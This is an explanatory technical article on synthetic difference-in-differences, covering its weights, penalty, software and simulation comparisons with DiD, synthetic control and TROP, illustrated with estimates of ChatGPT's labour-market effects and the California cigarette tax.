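$$(\hat v_0, \hat v) = \arg\min_{v_0,\,v}\; \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \Big(v_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T_{\text{pre}}} v_t Y_{it} - \bar Y_{i,\text{post}}\Big)^2, \qquad v_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T_{\text{pre}}} v_t = 1$$

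$\bar Y_{i,\text{post}}$ is control occupation $i$'s average outcome after the start date. Arkhangelsky and colleagues write the time weights as $\lambda_t$, but we use $v$ to avoid confusion with the loadings $\lambda_i$. The solution gives most weight to the earlier periods that best predict later outcomes across the control occupations.

The intercept $v_0$ allows employment in all controls to have risen or fallen by the same amount between the earlier and later periods. Without it, a general rise in employment would shift weight towards earlier periods with high employment, even if they did not otherwise resemble the later ones.

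In the example, the later shock is 4 and the earlier shocks are 0, 1 and 2. No weighted average of the earlier shocks reaches 4, so the best choice puts all the weight on period 3, when the shock is 2. The intercept is then 8/3, the average rise among the controls from period 3 to period 4.

Time weights often favour recent periods, but the formula doesn't require it. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), a study of GitHub's Copilot, presents this common result as if it were a rule when it describes SDID as giving higher weights to observations closer to the treatment. If the shock had fallen back to 0 in period 4, every control would have returned to its employment in period 1, and period 1 would have received all the weight. If the shock in period 4 had been 1, the average of its earlier values, the tie-breaking rule would have spread the weight evenly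 over the three periods, as DiD does.

For occupations after 2022, the time weights depend on what drove outcomes in the control occupations. If it was mainly interest rates, the last months before the release should get most of the weight, because rates were then closest to their later level, and the first months of the pandemic should get little.

Neither set of weights uses the later outcomes of the treated occupations. The unit weights use only outcomes from before the release, and the time weights use only control occupations, so the effect that the researcher is trying to measure cannot distort the choice of comparison. Spillovers can distort it if AI also changed employment in the less exposed occupations by different amounts, because those changes enter $\bar Y_{i,\text{post}}$ and shift the time weights.

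### The weighted regression

With both sets of weights in hand, the researcher estimates the effect by weighted least squares:

$$(\hat\tau, \hat\alpha, \hat\delta) = \arg\min_{\tau,\,\alpha,\,\delta}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \big(Y_{it} - \alpha_i - \delta_t - \tau W_{it}\big)^2\, \hat\omega_i\, \hat v_t$$

This is the two-way fixed-effects regression of ordinary DiD, except that each observation's weight is its occupation's weight times its period's weight. Each of the $N_{\text{tr}}$ treated occupations gets a weight of $1/N_{\text{tr}}$, and each of the $T_{\text{post}}$ post-treatment periods gets $1/T_{\text{post}}$.

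The result is always a difference between two changes:

$$\hat\tau = \Big(\bar Y_{\text{tr},\text{post}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_{\text{pre}}} \hat v_t \bar Y_{\text{tr},t}\Big) - \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \hat\omega_i \Big(\bar Y_{i,\text{post}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_{\text{pre}}} \hat v_t Y_{it}\Big)$$

To see why, we can write the treatment indicator as $W_{it} = D_i P_t$, where $D_i$ equals 1 for treated occupations and $P_t$ equals 1 after the release. Treated and control occupations each have a total weight of one, as do the earlier and later periods, so the weighted means of $D_i$ and $P_t$ are both ½. The occupation and month constants remove these means and leave $(D_i - \tfrac12)(P_t - \tfrac12)$, which equals +¼ for treated occupations after the release and for controls before it, and −¼ otherwise. The regression coefficient is the weighted sum of this quantity times $Y_{it}$, divided by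 the weighted sum of its square. The numerator is a quarter of the difference between the two changes, and the denominator is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac14$, so the coefficient equals the difference between the two changes.

In the example, treated employment rises from 34 in period 3 to 37 in period 4, a change of 3. The controls rise by 0, 2 and 6, and their weighted average rise is

$$\tfrac17 \times 0 + \tfrac27 \times 2 + \tfrac47 \times 6 = 4$$

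The estimate is $3 - 4 = -1$, which is the true effect.

The earlier formula for the bias of DiD carries over with weighted averages in place of plain ones. For given weights, and noise that averages to zero,

$$\text{bias} = \Big(\bar\lambda_T - \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \omega_i \lambda_i\Big)\Big(\bar F_{\text{post}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_{\text{pre}}} v_t F_t\Big)$$

The first bracket is the gap in loadings that remains after applying the unit weights, and the second is the gap in shocks that remains after applying the time weights. The next table applies the formula to different combinations of weights.

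| Weights on A, B, C | Weights on periods 1, 2, 3 | Loading gap | Shock gap | Bias | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 2/3 | 3 | +2 | +1 |
| Equal | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 2 | +4/3 | +1/3 |
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | Equal | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | +4 | +3 |

Time weights alone reduce the bias by a third, but the estimate is still +1/3, which has the wrong sign, because no earlier period had a shock as large as the later one. Unit weights alone remove all the bias in this example because there is no noise and a perfect match exists. With real data, both gaps are usually above zero, and the bias is proportional to their product. If unit weights remove three quarters of the loading gap and time weights remove half the shock gap, an eighth of the original bias remains.

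The last row leaves out the intercept $\omega_0$ but keeps the rest of SDID. All the weight goes to A again, as under synthetic control. The regression's occupation constants then remove the difference in level between A and the treated occupation, which lowers the estimate from +17 to +3. But A still has the wrong loading, so the estimate is further from the truth than plain DiD's.

### An effect for each period

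A single number hides whether an effect grew or faded, and with ChatGPT one would expect it to grow as more people used the tool. Clarke and colleagues show how to draw an event study from the SDID weights. For each period the researcher takes the gap between the treated average and the weighted controls, and subtracts the average gap before treatment, using the time weights:

$$\hat\tau_t = \Big(\bar Y_{\text{tr},t} - \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \hat\omega_i Y_{it}\Big) - \sum_{s=1}^{T_{\text{pre}}} \hat v_s \Big(\bar Y_{\text{tr},s} - \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \hat\omega_i Y_{is}\Big)$$

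An ordinary event study compares every month with a single base month, so an odd value in that month shifts every point on the plot. SDID uses a weighted baseline that can draw on several months. The SDID estimate is the average of $\hat\tau_t$ over the later periods.

In the example, the ordinary event study gives −1.33, −0.67, 0 and +0.33 for the four periods, a clear drift before the release. The SDID version gives 0, 0, 0 and −1. Its flat line before the release is weaker evidence than it would be in an ordinary event study, because the algorithm chose the unit weights to make it flat. A slope that remains before the release despite this weighting is a clear warning.

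### Why the penalty applies only to the unit weights

With a few hundred control occupations and a few dozen earlier months, many different sets of weights usually make the controls follow the treated path closely, some only by coincidence. Suppose employment of dental hygienists dipped in the same months as employment of accountants, for unrelated reasons. Without a penalty, the algorithm could give hygienists a large weight to reproduce those dips, and the weighted controls would stop tracking accountants after the release.

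The ridge penalty discourages this by increasing with the sum of squared weights, which is 1 when a single control gets all the weight and $1/N_{\text{co}}$ when $N_{\text{co}}$ controls share it equally. If noise in each control is independent and has variance $s^2$, the noise in their weighted average has variance $s^2 \sum_i \omega_i^2$. The unit weights therefore balance a closer match against a less noisy comparison.

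In *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, a 2020 draft of the 2021 article, Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues explain why they treat the time weights differently from the unit weights. They allow an occupation's noise to persist from one period to the next, but assume that, beyond the common shocks, noise in one occupation is unrelated to noise in another. If an occupation's noise persists, its recent employment helps predict its later employment, and heavy weight on a few recent months may be exactly right. There is no such reason to concentrate the unit weights on a few occupations, because noise in one occupation does not help predict noise in another.

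The assumption is less plausible for occupations than it sounds, because software developers and software testers often work for the same firms, and a wave of layoffs at those firms affects both. The model can treat the layoffs as a common shock, but the algorithm then has to find other controls that respond to it.

In practice the time weights do have a penalty, with $\zeta$ replaced by one millionth of the typical size of a monthly change. It is there only to select one set of weights when several earlier periods predict equally well.

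### How large the penalty is

The published procedure sets the strength of the unit-weight penalty by formula. Let $\Delta_{it} = Y_{i,t+1} - Y_{it}$ be the change in control occupation $i$ from one earlier period to the next, and $\bar\Delta$ the average of all these changes. Then

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N_{\text{co}}(T_{\text{pre}}-1)} \sum_{i \in \text{controls}}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_{\text{pre}}-1} (\Delta_{it} - \bar\Delta)^2, \qquad \zeta = (N_{\text{tr}}\, T_{\text{post}})^{1/4}\, \hat\sigma$$

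The first part, $\hat\sigma$, is how much one-period changes among the controls typically differ from their average. It makes the weights the same whether employment is counted in people or in thousands of people.

The second part raises the penalty as the number of treated observations grows. With 100 treated occupations and 24 later months, $\zeta$ is $2400^{1/4}\hat\sigma$, or about seven times $\hat\sigma$. Quispe and Grijalba had 120 treated countries and two later quarters, so their multiple was 3.9. The scaling makes some intuitive sense, because an average over many treated occupations and months contains little noise, so noise in a few heavily weighted controls would dominate the estimate.

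The 2020 draft had no such scaling and set $\zeta$ to roughly $\hat\sigma$. Its main application was California's tobacco tax increase of 1989, with one treated state and 12 post-treatment years. The published penalty for this application is about 1.9 times the draft's. The estimated fall in cigarette sales is 13.4 packs per person per year in the draft and 15.6 in the published article, a figure that Clarke and colleagues reproduce. The new penalty is the most obvious reason for the difference. Code written from the draft will produce different weights from code that uses the published formula.

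The four-occupation example shows how much the penalty can matter. With the time weight on period 3, the estimate as a function of $\zeta$ is

$$\hat\tau(\zeta) = -1 + \frac{12\,\zeta^2}{28 + 9\,\zeta^2}$$

| $\zeta$ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.55 | −0.90 |
| 1.25 (published formula) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 | −0.56 |
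| 3 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | +0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.33 |

As the penalty grows, the unit weights become more equal and the bias returns. At $\zeta = 3$, a researcher would conclude that ChatGPT had almost no effect. With an unlimited penalty, the unit weights are equal and only the time weights adjust the estimate, which is +1/3, as before.

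Even the published formula gives only a little over half the true effect. The changes among the controls are 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 3, so $\hat\sigma^2$ is 14/9 and $\hat\sigma$ is about 1.25. The example contains no noise, so all of this variation comes from the controls' different loadings. But $\hat\sigma$ increases with real differences in growth as well as with noise, and a larger $\hat\sigma$ spreads the weights more, which here only worsens the match.

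The example also has only three periods before the release. If the weighted controls have the wrong slope, their mismatch with the treated path accumulates. With a steady trend, the sum of squared mismatches grows roughly with the cube of the number of earlier periods, while the penalty grows only in proportion to that number. If the trend had run for 24 periods before the release, all else equal, the published formula would have given an estimate of −0.99. More controls also help, because the algorithm can then match the treated path and still spread the weights widely. The danger of a wrong slope is greatest for studies that use annual data and start only a few years before ChatGPT's release.

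A researcher can detect the problem by plotting the treated average against the weighted controls. In the example with the published penalty, the gap between them still widens by 0.22 thousand per period before the release, a third as fast as the gap with the unweighted controls.

### Software

The R package synthdid accompanies the original article. The researcher supplies the number of controls, the number of earlier periods and a table of outcomes with the control occupations in the first rows. The package finds the weights with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which starts from a valid set of weights and repeatedly shifts some weight to whichever control most improves the fit, so that the weights stay nonnegative and sum to one. After a first round of at most 100 steps, the package sets to zero every weight that is no more than a quarter of the largest and starts again from there, which favours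 a shorter list of controls. The package then computes the difference between the two changes directly, without running the regression.

To calculate $\hat\sigma$, synthdid divides by one less than the number of changes, as is usual for a sample standard deviation. In the example, dividing by 5 instead of 6 changes the estimate from −0.56 to −0.50. With hundreds of occupations, the difference is negligible.

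Researchers can also compute the two older estimators with the same package by changing a few settings. Equal weights on all controls and all earlier periods give DiD. Leaving out the unit intercept and the time weights, and setting the penalty near zero, gives synthetic control. Researchers can report all three estimates from the same data with little extra effort.

Clarke and colleagues wrote the equivalent Stata command, sdid, and report that it matches the R code wherever both can do the same calculation. Their command also handles treatments that start at different times, which synthdid does not. It runs SDID separately for each group of units that start treatment on the same date, comparing them with units that are never treated. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to groups with more treated observations. Studies of ChatGPT rarely need this feature because they have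 a single start date. For Python, diff-diff's *diff_diff.SyntheticDiD* sets the penalty the same way as synthdid.

Both synthdid and sdid can adjust for other variables that change over time, such as the share of an occupation's staff who work from home. They first subtract the estimated influence of these variables from the outcome, then apply SDID to what remains. By default, sdid estimates that influence from all occupations, including treated ones, while it searches for the weights. Clarke and colleagues warn that this can bias the result if the variables affect treated and control units differently over time. They also offer an alternative, proposed by Sebastian Kranz, that uses only untreated observations. In their example, which measures the effect of gender quotas on women's share of parliamentary seats, the two versions gave nearly identical estimates of 8.05 and 8.06 percentage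 points, but the default took 324 seconds to run and the alternative took 61.

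## How does it compare with difference-in-differences and synthetic control?

One formula covers DiD, synthetic control and SDID. Arkhangelsky and colleagues give each unit, here an occupation, an adjusted outcome $\hat\delta_i$, which is its average after the release minus a baseline from before it. The estimated effect is the treated occupations' average adjusted outcome minus a weighted average of the controls':

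$$\hat\tau = \hat\delta_{\text{tr}} - \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \hat\omega_i\, \hat\delta_i$$

The methods differ only in their weights and baselines. The table also includes synthetic control with an intercept, which lies between synthetic control and SDID.

| Method | Weights on controls | Baseline | Unaffected by a permanent shift in one occupation's level? | Unaffected by a shift common to all occupations in one month? |
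|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiD | Equal | Plain average of earlier periods | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic control | Match the treated path, level included | None | No | Yes |
| Synthetic control with intercept | Match the treated path's movements | Plain average of earlier periods | Yes | Yes |
| SDID | Match the treated path's movements, with a penalty | Time-weighted average of earlier periods | Yes | Yes, for a given penalty |

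If software developers earned $100 a week more in every month, both before and after ChatGPT's release, only the synthetic control estimate would change, because that method would have to match a higher level of pay.

The last cell of the table includes a condition because a month in which employment collapsed everywhere, such as April 2020, widens the spread of monthly changes among the controls. The wider spread raises the penalty, which makes the unit weights more even.

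Doudchenko and Imbens (2016), in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, write the same comparison as a prediction of what would have happened to the treated group:

$$\hat Y_{\text{tr},\text{post}}(0) = \mu + \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \omega_i\, \bar Y_{i,\text{post}}$$

Synthetic control sets $\mu$ to zero. DiD sets it to the average gap between treated and control occupations in the earlier periods, and SDID uses the time-weighted average of that gap.

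With hundreds of control occupations and a few dozen earlier months, ordinary least squares has no unique solution for the intercept $\mu$ and the weights, so every method must restrict them. Doudchenko and Imbens want researchers to justify each restriction for their data. For example, setting the intercept to zero and making the weights sum to one makes it hard to predict a unit whose outcome is always the highest or lowest. This is a drawback when the outcome is pay, because exposed occupations tend to pay more. Doudchenko and Imbens would also allow negative weights where they improve the prediction, but SDID does not allow them.

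The bias formulas show what synthetic control gives up by having no baseline. Athey, Imbens and colleagues (2025), in *Triply Robust Panel Estimators*, derive them for all three methods. In the latent factor model, the bias of synthetic control for given weights is

$$\Big(\bar\alpha_T - \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \omega_i \alpha_i\Big) + \Big(\bar\lambda_T - \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \omega_i \lambda_i\Big)\bar F_{\text{post}}$$

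where $\bar\alpha_T$ is the treated group's average lasting level. DiD and SDID multiply the gap in loadings by the *change* in the shock. Synthetic control multiplies it by the shock's full size after the release and adds any remaining gap in levels. In the four-occupation example, the bias is $10 + 2 \times 4 = 18$, which turns a true effect of −1 into an estimate of +17. Synthetic control therefore needs a close match over a long period, because only then are both gaps likely to be small.

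### The California cigarette tax

Arkhangelsky and colleagues used all three methods to estimate the effect of Proposition 99, California's 1989 cigarette tax increase. The data cover California and 38 control states from 1970 to 2000, including 19 years before the increase. The table shows the estimated effect in packs per person per year.

| | DiD | Synthetic control | SDID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | −27.3 | −19.6 | −15.6 |
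| 2020 draft | −27.4 | −19.8 | −13.4 |
| Standard error in the draft | 16.4 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

The figures in the first row come from a run of the synthdid package, as reported in mlsynth's *SDID*, a replication page for a Python package. Only the SDID estimate differs much between the two versions. In the draft, that estimate is less than two standard errors from zero.

DiD gives the largest effect because cigarette sales in California were already falling relative to those in other states before 1989, and DiD counts the continued decline as part of the tax's effect. Synthetic control reduces this problem by matching California's earlier sales with a mixture of six states. But it subtracts no baseline, so any gap remaining in the late 1980s counts as part of the effect. The SDID estimate by Arkhangelsky and colleagues puts almost all the time weight on 1986, 1987 and 1988, and therefore measures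 the change from those three years.

SDID also spreads its unit weights over more states than synthetic control does. In the draft, New Hampshire alone strongly influenced both the DiD and the synthetic control estimates, but no state influenced the SDID estimate as strongly. SDID's standard error was less than half of DiD's, even though SDID is more flexible, because the weighted states followed California more closely.

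According to the draft, SDID is often more credible than synthetic control when their estimates differ. The California data cannot show whether this is true, because nobody knows how much Californians would have smoked without the tax.

### False laws with no effect

Arkhangelsky and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data in which the true effect was known to be zero. They started with women's average log wages in 50 American states over 40 years, from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. They fitted a four-factor model to these wages and added random noise as persistent as the part of wages the model did not explain.

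The researchers then assigned a made-up law to as many as ten states for the last ten years of the data. Every method would have been right on average if all states had been equally likely to get the law, so they based the probabilities on real laws. They used a logistic regression to estimate how a state's minimum-wage law was related to its lasting wage level and its response to common shocks, then drew the treated states with the resulting probabilities. They did the same with abortion and gun laws. States with the made-up law therefore tended to have different wage trends from the others, much as exposed occupations do.

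A second set of simulations used GDP data from 111 countries over 48 years, ending in 2007 so that the false treatment would not overlap with the Great Recession. A country's probability of treatment depended on whether it was a democracy or on its level of education.

Athey and colleagues later repeated these simulations 1,000 times per setting. Bias is the average error, and root-mean-square error (RMSE) also reflects how much the estimates vary across simulations. Both are measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

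| Outcome and basis for false treatment | DiD RMSE | SC RMSE | SDID RMSE | DiD bias | SC bias | SDID bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log wages, minimum-wage laws | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Unemployment rate, minimum-wage laws | 0.384 | 0.226 | 0.214 | 0.356 | 0.165 | 0.156 |
| Log GDP, democracy | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.176 | 0.001 | −0.011 |

SDID has the smallest RMSE in all three rows. Its advantage over DiD is largest for GDP, where countries' growth rates differ most persistently. Its advantage over synthetic control is smaller, and the draft overstated it. The draft reported an RMSE of 0.046 for synthetic control on wages, probably because it added a penalty to that method's weights too.

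SDID is less accurate than a simpler method when the data fit that method's assumptions exactly. Athey and colleagues removed the part of wages that came from states responding differently to common shocks. This made trends parallel, and DiD had an RMSE of 0.013, compared with 0.018 for SDID. SDID did worse because its uneven weights reduce precision, and there was no longer a bias for them to correct.

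When the researchers instead kept the uneven shocks and removed lasting differences between states, synthetic control did best, with an RMSE of 0.022 compared with 0.029 for SDID, because subtracting a baseline only added noise. This result matters less for studies of ChatGPT because occupations have large and lasting differences in pay.

Truly parallel trends also seem to be uncommon. Athey and colleagues split each dataset into an earlier and a later half and tested whether each unit's level was the same in both, after allowing for changes common to all units. They rejected this for 58 percent of states in the unemployment data, 76 percent of states in the wage data and 91 percent of countries in the GDP data. Adding one common shock that affects units by different amounts reduced prediction errors by 11 percent for unemployment, 23 percent for wages and 56 percent for GDP.

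### Unemployment is harder than wages

SDID reduces DiD's bias less for unemployment, the outcome in several studies of generative AI, than for wages. In the simulations, 44 percent of DiD's bias remains for unemployment, compared with 27 percent for wages. Bias accounts for about half of SDID's mean squared error for unemployment.

The likely reason is that noise in the unemployment data obscures the past movements that SDID uses to choose its weights. That noise is about 1.5 times as large as the uneven responses to common shocks, whereas in the wage data the two are about equal.

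The ranking of the methods also changes with the number of treated states and years. The next table gives the RMSE for unemployment.

| States and years with the false law | DiD | Synthetic control | SDID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states, 10 years | 0.384 | 0.226 | 0.214 |
| 1 state, 10 years | 0.517 | 0.400 | 0.391 |
| 10 states, 1 year | 0.267 | 0.302 | 0.301 |
| 1 state, 1 year | 0.629 | 0.688 | 0.713 |

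DiD does worst over ten years and best over one year. Noise averages out little in a single year, so the precision of equal weights is valuable. The shocks also have less time to drift from their earlier average, which limits DiD's bias.

A study that counts half of all occupations as treated and follows them for two or three years averages out much more noise than a study of a single state. Any bias left after weighting is therefore a larger share of the error, and a narrow confidence interval doesn't account for it. An SDID event study may be less precise than an ordinary one, because each point covers only one month.

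### Methods that estimate the shocks

With interactive fixed effects, a researcher estimates the common shocks directly. She chooses how many shocks to allow, uses the untreated observations to estimate the shocks and how strongly each occupation responds to them, and then predicts what would have happened to the treated occupations without treatment. According to Athey and colleagues, this can work well when a few shocks explain most of the common movement, but those shocks often need to be strong relative to the noise. If she allows too few shocks, the omitted ones can still bias the estimate.

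Matrix completion avoids choosing the number of shocks. It arranges the outcomes without treatment in a table of occupations by months, in which the cells for treated occupations after the release are blank. It then fills the blanks by solving

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\delta,\,L}\; \sum_{\text{untreated } (i,t)} \big(Y_{it} - \alpha_i - \delta_t - L_{it}\big)^2 + \kappa\, \lVert L \rVert_*$$

$L_{it}$ is the combined contribution of all uneven shocks to occupation $i$ in month $t$. The nuclear norm $\lVert L \rVert_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values, is small when a few weak patterns account for all of $L$. A very large $\kappa$ forces $L$ to zero and gives DiD. A moderate $\kappa$ still shrinks the estimated shocks, which can leave some bias. In the main simulation, matrix completion had a bias of 0.187 for unemployment, compared with 0.156 for SDID. But it had a smaller RMSE than SDID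 for hours worked and in the last three rows of the unemployment table.

Augmented synthetic control, which Eli Ben-Michael, Avi Feller and Jesse Rothstein proposed in 2018, takes ordinary synthetic control and corrects its remaining mismatch with a regression. If $\hat m_i$ is the regression's prediction of occupation $i$'s later outcome from its earlier ones, the predicted outcome without treatment is

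$$\sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \omega_i\, \bar Y_{i,\text{post}} + \Big(\hat m_{\text{tr}} - \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \omega_i\, \hat m_i\Big)$$

SDID has the same form as augmented synthetic control, with $\hat m_i = \sum_t v_t Y_{it}$, because its time weights $v_t$ are the coefficients of a restricted regression of later outcomes on earlier ones. Augmented synthetic control commonly uses a ridge regression, whose coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. This lets it extrapolate to an occupation outside the range of the controls, but the result then depends more on the regression being right. Athey and colleagues did not include augmented synthetic control in their simulations.

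The triply robust panel estimator (TROP) combines unit weights, time weights and a model of the shocks. For each treated occupation and month, it minimises the matrix-completion formula with a weight on every untreated observation. The weight declines exponentially with the observation's distance in time from the treated month and with the difference between its unit's past outcomes and those of the treated occupation. The researcher chooses the rates of decline and $\kappa$ by treating each untreated observation in turn as if it were treated, estimating its effect, and picking the settings that keep these estimated effects closest to zero.

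The bias of TROP is at most the product of the loading gap, the shock gap and the error in the shock model. If unit and time weights reduce DiD's bias to an eighth of its original size, and the shock model captures 60 percent of each shock's contribution, the remaining bias is 40 percent of that eighth, or a twentieth of DiD's original bias.

The next table compares the RMSE of methods that use one, two or all three of these corrections. The second row is DiD with TROP's time weights.

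| Method | Wages | Unemployment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiD | 0.049 | 0.384 | 0.198 |
| Time weights only | 0.025 | 0.248 | 0.039 |
| Unit weights only (synthetic control with intercept) | 0.032 | 0.221 | 0.039 |
| SDID | 0.029 | 0.214 | 0.036 |
| TROP | 0.025 | 0.203 | 0.023 |

Using either the unit weights or the time weights alone gives most of the improvement over DiD, as expected if the bias is a product of two gaps. For wages, just giving more weight to recent years does better than SDID. TROP does much better than SDID for GDP but only slightly better for unemployment.

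Athey and colleagues tested six estimators in 21 settings, adding data on German reunification, the Basque conflict, California smoking and the Mariel boatlift, which brought Cuban refugees to Miami in 1980. TROP had the smallest RMSE in 20 settings, and the median RMSE of SDID was 28 percent larger than TROP's. SDID had a larger RMSE than DiD in three settings, synthetic control in four and matrix completion in six. These counts are approximate because the paper's tables are sometimes inconsistent. For example, for Basque GDP with randomly assigned treatment, DiD's RMSE is 9.1 times TROP's in one table and 3.5 times in another.

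The tests may also favour TROP. The simulated outcomes come from a model with exactly four factors, which suits a method designed to find a small number of shocks. The simulated noise is independent across units, which is doubtful for occupations. TROP's unit weights depend on differences in level, so a high-paid occupation may have few close controls even if many other occupations have moved in parallel with it.

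SDID did worst on the boatlift data, which cover wages in 44 cities over only 19 years. In predictions of Miami's own wages before the refugees arrived, SDID's RMSE was 93 percent larger than synthetic control's, and DiD's was 35 percent larger. The short panel may partly explain this. In the GDP simulations, the methods performed about equally well with ten or fewer earlier years, and TROP did better only with more. SDID may therefore offer little advantage in a study of ChatGPT that uses annual data starting in, say, 2015.

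Because the ranking varies so much, Athey and colleagues recommend that researchers run simulations based on their own data before choosing a method. For occupations, a researcher could fit a factor model to outcomes from before ChatGPT, assign false treatments with probabilities that depend on exposure, and see which estimator gives estimates closest to zero. She would need to do this separately for pay and unemployment, since the best method may differ between them.

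## What must be true for the estimate to be right, and how is its uncertainty measured?

SDID could recover the true effect exactly in the noiseless four-occupation example. Real estimates contain an error, which Arkhangelsky and colleagues split into noise, remaining bias from common shocks, and the cost of estimating the weights. They imagine a researcher who knows how every occupation responds to every shock, and how noisy the data are, but not the particular noise in each month. They call the weights she would choose oracle weights, written here as $\tilde\omega$ and $\tilde v$. The error is then

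$$\hat\tau - \tau = \underbrace{\varepsilon(\tilde\omega, \tilde v)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{B(\tilde\omega, \tilde v)}_{\text{remaining bias}} + \underbrace{\hat\tau(\hat\omega, \hat v) - \hat\tau(\tilde\omega, \tilde v)}_{\text{cost of estimating the weights}}$$

The size of the noise depends on how many observations the estimate averages over. If the noise in each observation is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$, then

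$$\text{Var}\big[\varepsilon(\tilde\omega, \tilde v)\big] = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{N_{\text{tr}}} + \sum_{i \in \text{controls}} \tilde\omega_i^2\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{T_{\text{post}}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T_{\text{pre}}} \tilde v_t^2\Big)$$

With 46 treated occupations, 46 equally weighted controls, 47 earlier months and 21 later ones, the standard error is $0.055\sigma$ if the time weights are equal over all the earlier months and $0.13\sigma$ if they fall on just three. With one treated occupation instead of 46, the standard error is nearly five times as large in either case. Chen and colleagues estimate a separate effect for each exposed occupation and plot the results as a histogram, so some of the histogram's spread must be noise.

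In simulations where parallel trends held, *Small Samples and Short Panels* found that SDID's variance was between 1.09 and 2.25 times DiD's, and usually less than 1.5 times. The loss of precision was smaller with more controls and larger with longer panels. The paper advises against SDID as the main analysis when parallel trends is plausible.

Estimating the weights introduces error because some controls match the treated path by chance. This error tends to be small when the oracle weights fit the past well and are spread over many controls.

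### Double robustness

The remaining bias from each shock is the loading gap times the shock gap, so it is zero if either the unit weights close the loading gap or the time weights close the shock gap. Arkhangelsky and colleagues call this double robustness. With several shocks, the unit weights can balance some and the time weights the others.

In the original example, the unit weights alone were enough to make the estimate right, but the time weights can do so when the unit weights fail. Suppose the treated occupation had a loading of 4, higher than any control's, and the shock fell back to 0 in period 4. With a true effect of −1, treated employment would be 30, 34, 38 and then 29 thousand. All the unit weight goes to control C, which leaves a loading gap of 1, but all the time weight goes to period 1, when the shock was also 0. From period 1 to period 4, treated employment falls by 1 and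 C's doesn't change, so the estimate is −1, whereas DiD would give −3.7.

*Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) uses the same term for another estimator, which is right if either parallel trends or a synthetic control condition holds.

### Nobody can test whether the balance lasts

Double robustness requires that weights chosen to match the treated occupation's past also match what would have happened to it after the start date without the treatment. Researchers cannot check this from the data.

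Return to the original example and suppose that a large employer moves abroad in period 4 for reasons unrelated to AI, taking 2 thousand jobs in the treated occupation with it. Employment is now 35 thousand instead of 37. Without ChatGPT it would have been 36, so the true effect is still −1. SDID compares the treated change with the weighted change among the controls:

$$\hat\tau = (35 - 34) - 4 = -3$$

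The researcher couldn't detect this problem from the output. The weights don't depend on the treated occupation's later outcomes, so they stay the same. The event study shows 0, 0, 0 and −3, which looks like a clean effect. DiD happens to give the correct answer of −1 here, because its bias of +2 cancels the effect of losing the employer.

In the bias formula, the employer's move is a new shock with a loading of 1 for the treated occupation and 0 for the controls. It was absent from all earlier periods, so the unit weights could not be set to match occupations on their response to it, and there was no similar period for the time weights to emphasize. Arkhangelsky and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption has no clear testable implications and that ruling out such shocks may require historical knowledge.

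High US interest rates pose a milder version of this problem for a panel that starts in 2021. Adding older data that include earlier rate rises would help only if occupations still respond to rates as they did then.

Liu (2025), in *Synthetic Parallel Trends*, objects that each method in this family uses a single choice of weights, which rests on untestable and often fragile assumptions. Liu's framework instead allows every set of weights that makes the trends parallel. Suppose the departing employer takes its 2 thousand jobs from control B rather than from the treated occupation. Putting half the weight on B and half on C now gives an estimate of 0, putting one third on A and two thirds on C gives −1, and the SDID weights give −0.43. All three sets of weights fit the past perfectly, so a cautious researcher would report the range from −1 to 0. Reporting a range doesn't help when the employer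 takes the jobs from the treated occupation, because every set of weights that fits the past perfectly then gives −3.

### The formal conditions

Arkhangelsky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining bias and the error from estimating the weights become negligible relative to the noise. The SDID estimate then follows a normal distribution centred on the true effect, which justifies an ordinary confidence interval. Most of the conditions describe what happens as the panel grows without limit.

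The table shows them alongside a Finnish panel. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2024), in *Assessing Early Labor Market Effects of Generative AI*, compared the most exposed tenth of Finnish occupations with the least exposed tenth, a total of 92 occupations with about 46 in each group. Their data cover 47 months before ChatGPT's release and 21 months after it.

| Condition | In symbols | Finnish panel |
|---|---|---|
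| Many controls and earlier periods, in similar numbers | $N_{\text{co}}$ and $T_{\text{pre}}$ grow without limit, and $T_{\text{pre}}/N_{\text{co}}$ stays within fixed positive bounds | 46 and 47, a ratio of about 1 |
| Many treated observations | $N_{\text{tr}}T_{\text{post}} \to \infty$ | 966 |
| A small treated block | $\dfrac{N_{\text{co}}}{N_{\text{tr}}T_{\text{post}}\max(N_{\text{tr}},T_{\text{post}})\log^2 N_{\text{co}}} \to \infty$ | 0.00007 |
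| Few strong shocks | It is enough that the rank of the systematic part is below $\sqrt{\min(T_{\text{pre}},N_{\text{co}})}$ | Rank of 6 or less |
| Dispersed unit weights | $\sqrt{\sum_i \tilde\omega_i^2}$ is far below $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{tr}}T_{\text{post}}\log N_{\text{co}}}$ | At least 0.147, against a benchmark of 0.016 |
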